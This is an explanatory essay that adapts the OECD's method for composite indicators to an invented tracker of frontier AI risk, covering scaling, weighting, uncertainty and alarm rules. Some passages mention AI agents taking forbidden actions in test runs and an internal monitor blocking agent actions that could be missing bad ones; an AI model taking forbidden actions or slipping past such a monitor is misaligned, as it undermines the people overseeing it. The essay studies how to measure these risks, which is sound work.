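A composite indicator is a single figure made by scaling, weighting and combining several measures. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building one. It mainly covers comparisons between countries and lists change over time as a topic that needs more attention, so an AI tracker has to adapt some of the steps.

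The first step is to decide what the combined signal should measure. Suppose a tracker is meant to show whether the risk from the most capable AI systems rose or fell between the first and third quarters of a year, with a higher score meaning more risk. The OECD warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as when an index of innovation performance counts both research spending and the new products that result. By the same reasoning, the number of safety researchers does not belong in this tracker, because it is an input.

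The next step is to choose the measures. The invented tracker uses four.

| Measure | First quarter | Third quarter | Value that scores 0 | Value that scores 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index of the best model | 160 | 166 | 130 | 190 |
| New skills, from a fixed list of 20 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| Tests, out of 40, on which the best model is still below domain experts | 16 | 14 | 40 | 0 |
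| Test runs in which an agent takes a forbidden action | 12% | 8% | 0% | 20% |

Real data would have gaps. The OECD distinguishes values that are missing by chance from values that are missing because of what they are, as when people with high incomes decline to report them. A safety result is missing for the second reason when a laboratory leaves it out because it is poor. No statistical test can detect this, and filling the gap with an average would reward the laboratory for withholding the result. A safer approach is to leave the gap visible, or to show how the score would change under a good and a bad result.

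The tracker then has to put its measures on a common scale. It uses

scaled value = 100 × (value − value that scores 0) / (value that scores 100 − value that scores 0)

This gives the following values.

| Measure | First quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| New skills | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Closeness to domain experts | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Forbidden actions | 60 | 40 | −20 |

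The OECD's version of this formula uses the lowest and highest values in the data. In a tracker, past quarters' scores would change whenever a model set a new record. Fixed end points avoid this, but someone has to choose them.

Ranking is simpler than scaling and is not affected by extreme values, but it discards the size of the differences. For example, Axios reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index, though its grade was still only a D+.

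### How the weights reverse the verdict

Most composite indicators use equal weights, according to the OECD. For the invented tracker, this could mean two different things.

| Meaning of "equal weights" | First quarter | Third quarter | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter for each of the four measures | 47.5 | 50.0 | Risk rose |
| Half for the three capability measures together, half for safety | 51.7 | 46.7 | Risk fell |

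The risk score rises if safety has less than a third of the total weight and falls if it has more. The OECD points out that if an index weights every measure equally, groups with more measures get more influence. Someone who added two more capability benchmarks to the tracker would therefore reduce the weight on safety without deciding to.

The end points also act as hidden weights. If the tracker gave 100 points to a violation rate of 40% instead of 20%, the fall from 12% to 8% would subtract 10 points instead of 20. With half the weight on safety, the overall score would then stay the same.

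Combining the measures requires a weight for each, and the OECD calls such weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. One method is to have experts divide a budget of points among the measures, which works for up to about 10 or 12 measures. Another is principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used to test safety benchmarks. It gives little weight to a measure that does not correlate with the others, so a safety test that is independent of capability, which is the most useful kind, would count least.

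Adding weighted scores allows a good result on one measure to make up for a bad result on another. The OECD illustrates this with the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking of countries. Finland scores higher than Japan overall (74 to 70), despite scoring much lower on patents (19 to 100). That may be acceptable when ranking countries on technology, but an AI model's low rate of forbidden actions may not make up for a new ability to help build a weapon.

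Multiplying the scores, as in the geometric mean from the dispute over the AGI Score, does not solve this problem here. If a model took no forbidden actions, like GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's own test, its risk score would be zero however capable it was.

The OECD also describes methods that allow no such trade-offs. They compare two cases measure by measure and ignore the size of each difference. In the invented tracker, the third quarter is worse on three measures and better on one. It is worse overall if all measures have equal weight, but the result is a tie if safety gets half the weight.

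### How uncertain is the result?

Suppose that each quarter's safety figure comes from 200 test runs, the capability index has a 90% margin of error of ±3 points, and the other two measures are exact. If all four measures have equal weight, the risk score rises by 2.5 points, with a 95% range of −5 to +10. If safety has half the weight, the score falls by 5 points, with a range of −20 to +10. Both ranges include zero, so neither weighting shows whether risk rose or fell.

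Most of this uncertainty comes from the safety tests. With 200 runs per quarter, a fall from 12% to 8% is a drop from 24 violations to 16, which could easily be chance. The tracker would need about 430 runs per quarter for a fall of that size to equal its margin of error.

A sensitivity test changes one choice at a time, or all of them at once, to measure how often the verdict changes. The OECD runs one by drawing each weight at random between 0 and 1, dividing the weights by their sum, and repeating this 10,000 times. For the invented tracker, about 72% of random weightings of the four measures would show risk rising. If capability and safety were each given a single random weight as a group, only 25% would. The test's result therefore depends on how the measures were grouped beforehand.

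The OECD also recommends comparing a composite with an outside measure. Its technology index, for example, accounts for 47% of the variation in income per person among OECD countries. For AI risk, the natural comparison is harm per use, but good data on both harm and use are hard to get.

### Subtracting safety from capability

A simpler proposal is to subtract a safety score from a capability score and see which is ahead. The difference is zero whether both scores are 40 or both are 90, but a failure in the second case could do much more damage.

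What the scores mean determines how much worse the second case is. Suppose a safety score of 90 means that a system fails in 10% of dangerous situations, and a score of 40 means that it fails in 60%. Three formulas then give different answers.

| Formula for risk | Both scores 40 | Both scores 90 | Verdict on the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability − safety | 0 | 0 | Equally risky |
| Capability × failure rate | 24 | 9 | Less risky |
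| Damage × failure rate, if damage doubles with every 10 points of capability | 0.6 | 3.2 | More than five times as risky |

The last formula sets the damage from one failure at capability 40 to 1. Choosing between the formulas requires knowing how damage grows with capability, which nobody has measured. A reader who sees only a difference of zero would not know that this measurement is missing.

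Subtraction also works badly when the safety measure mostly reflects capability. In their research on safetywashing, Ren and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.89 between supposed safety benchmarks and capability. Two measures with a correlation of 0.9 share 81% of their variance (0.9 squared). Adding them therefore largely counts capability twice, while subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, so the result hardly moves.

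Measurement errors do not cancel in the same way, so the difference between two fairly precise measures can be very noisy. Suppose both measures have a standard deviation of 1, and random error makes up 4% of each one's variance. The difference has a standard deviation of only 0.45, and error makes up 40% of its variance.

A high correlation does not prove that a measure is useless, though. The OECD gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website. Their correlation was 0.88 in 2003, but they may still measure different things. Likewise, the remaining 19% of a safety benchmark's variance could contain the part that matters, and it would then be better to isolate that part than to subtract the whole score.

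Effort is also a poor measure for the safety side of the subtraction. Globaia reports Anthropic's figure that 6% of the company's research computing power went to safety in one week of July 2026. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic counted work that helped capability and safety equally as capability work. Even with a perfect definition, the share would be hard to interpret. If a company tripled its total computing power and cut the safety share from 6% to 4%, it would do twice as much safety computing as before. Neither the share nor the amount of safety computing measures how much risk the work removed.

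Monitoring data have a related problem. According to Globaia, Anthropic's live monitor blocks about one in 47,000 actions by the company's internal agents. If that rate halved, the agents might be behaving better, or the monitor might be missing more bad actions.

### The case for one number

The best argument for a single figure is that people will combine the evidence anyway. A minister who looks at four charts and decides that the risk is growing has weighted them, probably without noticing. A published formula lets others see and criticise the weights. A single figure is also easier to communicate, which matters if everyone would otherwise ignore the evidence.

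The OECD describes a long dispute between people who want a single summary figure and people who prefer to stop at a good set of separate indicators. It notes that composite indicators attract public interest and can encourage better data, but it does not take a side. It quotes the United Nations' argument in defence of the Human Development Index that bad data are a reason to improve the data, not to abandon the index.

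This is a good defence of a composite with a published formula. It is a much weaker defence of the AI Safety Clock, because IMD does not state any weights. It also depends on readers looking beyond the headline, and headlines exist because many won't. A composite might work as an introduction to the separate measures if its makers show alongside it which weights would reverse the verdict.

A composite score has a more basic weakness as a guide to decisions. Readers who see only a rise from 47.5 to 50 can't tell whether to strengthen computer security, repeat a test or do nothing, but they might be able to if they knew which new skill caused it.

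### A panel of readings with an alarm rule

The alternative is to keep the measures separate and agree in advance what counts as an alarm. Sarma and colleagues favour this kind of approach. They argue that several imperfect signals are more useful than any single definitive metric.

Using several indicators also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose three indicators are independent, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any quarter and a 60% chance of detecting a real change in the quarter when it happens.

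| Rule for sounding the alarm | False alarm in a quarter | At least one false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator fires | 5% | 19% | 60% |
| At least one of three fires | 14% | 46% | 94% |
| At least two of three fire | 0.7% | 3% | 65% |
| All three fire | 0.01% | 0.05% | 22% |

Requiring two of the three indicators to signal a change catches more real changes and causes fewer false alarms than relying on a single indicator. Accepting a signal from any one of the three catches nearly every real change, but causes a false alarm almost every other year.

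How likely an alarm is to be right also depends on how common real changes are. If a real change happens in 5% of quarters, an alarm from at least one indicator is right about 26% of the time, and an alarm from at least two is right about 82% of the time.

These figures hold only if the indicators' errors are independent, which is rare for AI indicators. A capability index, a list of new skills and a comparison with experts may all draw on the same benchmarks, so one leaked set of answers could trigger false alarms in all three. Suppose such a shared fault occurs in 3% of quarters, and each indicator's total false-alarm rate is still 5%. At least two indicators then give false alarms in 3.1% of quarters instead of 0.7%, and an alarm from at least two indicators is correct only about half the time.

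METR's study of Anthropic shows how this overlap could arise. Part of its evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A panel that displayed both this speed-up and the public index would appear to have two separate sources of evidence, but much of that evidence would be of the same kind. METR's interviews with staff are a more independent check.

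Combining alarms works better when the signals can fail for different reasons. In Howe's combined rule for small models, for example, one signal came from inside the model and the other from its behaviour, and each gave false alarms when used alone.

Howe also found that an alarm designed to limit false alarms can fail when conditions change. In a separate set of 466 training runs, a forecaster that combined several signals to limit false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 training steps under familiar conditions. When Howe changed how the models trained, the warning largely disappeared, because the change disrupted the signals that the forecaster used to avoid false alarms. A simpler signal still worked, but was more prone to false alarms elsewhere. An AI tracker could fail in the same way if its baseline for normal progress came from the period before reasoning models and it was then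 used on models built differently.

### A workable design

A useful tracker could start with the four measures from the invented composite, but with a separate alarm threshold and response for each. The thresholds here are examples.

| Reading | When the alarm sounds | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Even the low end of the estimated growth over the past year is above the average rate of the previous two years | Evaluators retest old and new models on one fixed set of tests within 30 days |
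| New skills | A model has at least one verified success in 20 private attempts at a listed dangerous task | The developer takes the precaution agreed for that task |
| Distance to domain experts | The best model beats the experts' median on 8 of 10 private tests | Governments review plans that assume experts are still ahead |
| Forbidden actions | The high end of the estimated rate is above 5% | The developer limits the agent's access until it passes a new test |

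The rule for dangerous skills is strict because missing one could cause serious harm. It would have a 96% chance of catching a model that succeeds on 15% of attempts, but only a 64% chance of catching one that succeeds on 5%.

Under the rule for forbidden actions, a model can set off the alarm because it has had too few test runs. A model with no violations in 50 runs would still set it off, because its true violation rate could be as high as almost 6%, at 95% confidence. The developer would have to run more tests to clear the alarm.

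One alarm should be enough for a response that takes little effort, such as repeating a test. A disruptive response, such as pausing a training run, should normally require two alarms from readings that share no tests. A verified dangerous skill is a reasonable exception, because waiting for a second alarm could defeat the purpose of the precaution.

Different policies should also rely on different evidence. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing safety precautions on what AI systems can do, and workforce policy on observed changes in jobs and productivity. They add that annual assessments may be too slow if AI develops quickly, so the panel should publish at least quarterly.

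The makers of a combined signal should write down the tests, thresholds and responses before they see the results. When they have to change a test, they should create a new, dated version. Globaia had to replace its main capability chart in November 2026 because version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index covered only the newest models, which broke the comparison with 2023. The makers can avoid this by running the old and new versions on the same models for a few quarters and joining the results into one line only after checking how they compare.

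The tests should be private, and Sarma and colleagues recommend that organisations outside the leading laboratories maintain them. Some tests could get new questions every month. Because readers can't see the questions, they have to trust whoever holds them, much as they have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence that Anthropic redacted. A second evaluator with full access could check the questions, and the panel could publish each set after retiring it.

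Every reading of the combined signal should be given as a range, because a single figure would hide uncertainty that matters for safety planning. METR's best estimate was that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. At a factor of 1.3, one year would bring about 16 months of progress at the old rate, while at a factor of 3 it would bring three years. A safety plan that works at the low end could be far too slow at the high end.

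Finally, the panel needs a public record of its hits, misses and false alarms, with the definition of a hit fixed in advance. For comparison, Globaia reports that in August 2026 even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of progress as fast as METR estimated in November at less than 4%. If METR is right, that was a clear miss, and leaving it out of the record would make the group's later forecasts look more reliable than they are. Howe's paper sets a good example by reporting its failed predictions along with the successful ones.

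Such a record will take years to prove much. A rule with no false alarms in its first 15 quarters could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of 18%, and it would take 59 quarters without one, or almost 15 years, to show that the rate was below 5%. Running the rules on simulated data in which nothing changes would give an earlier estimate, but only for the kinds of error the simulation includes.
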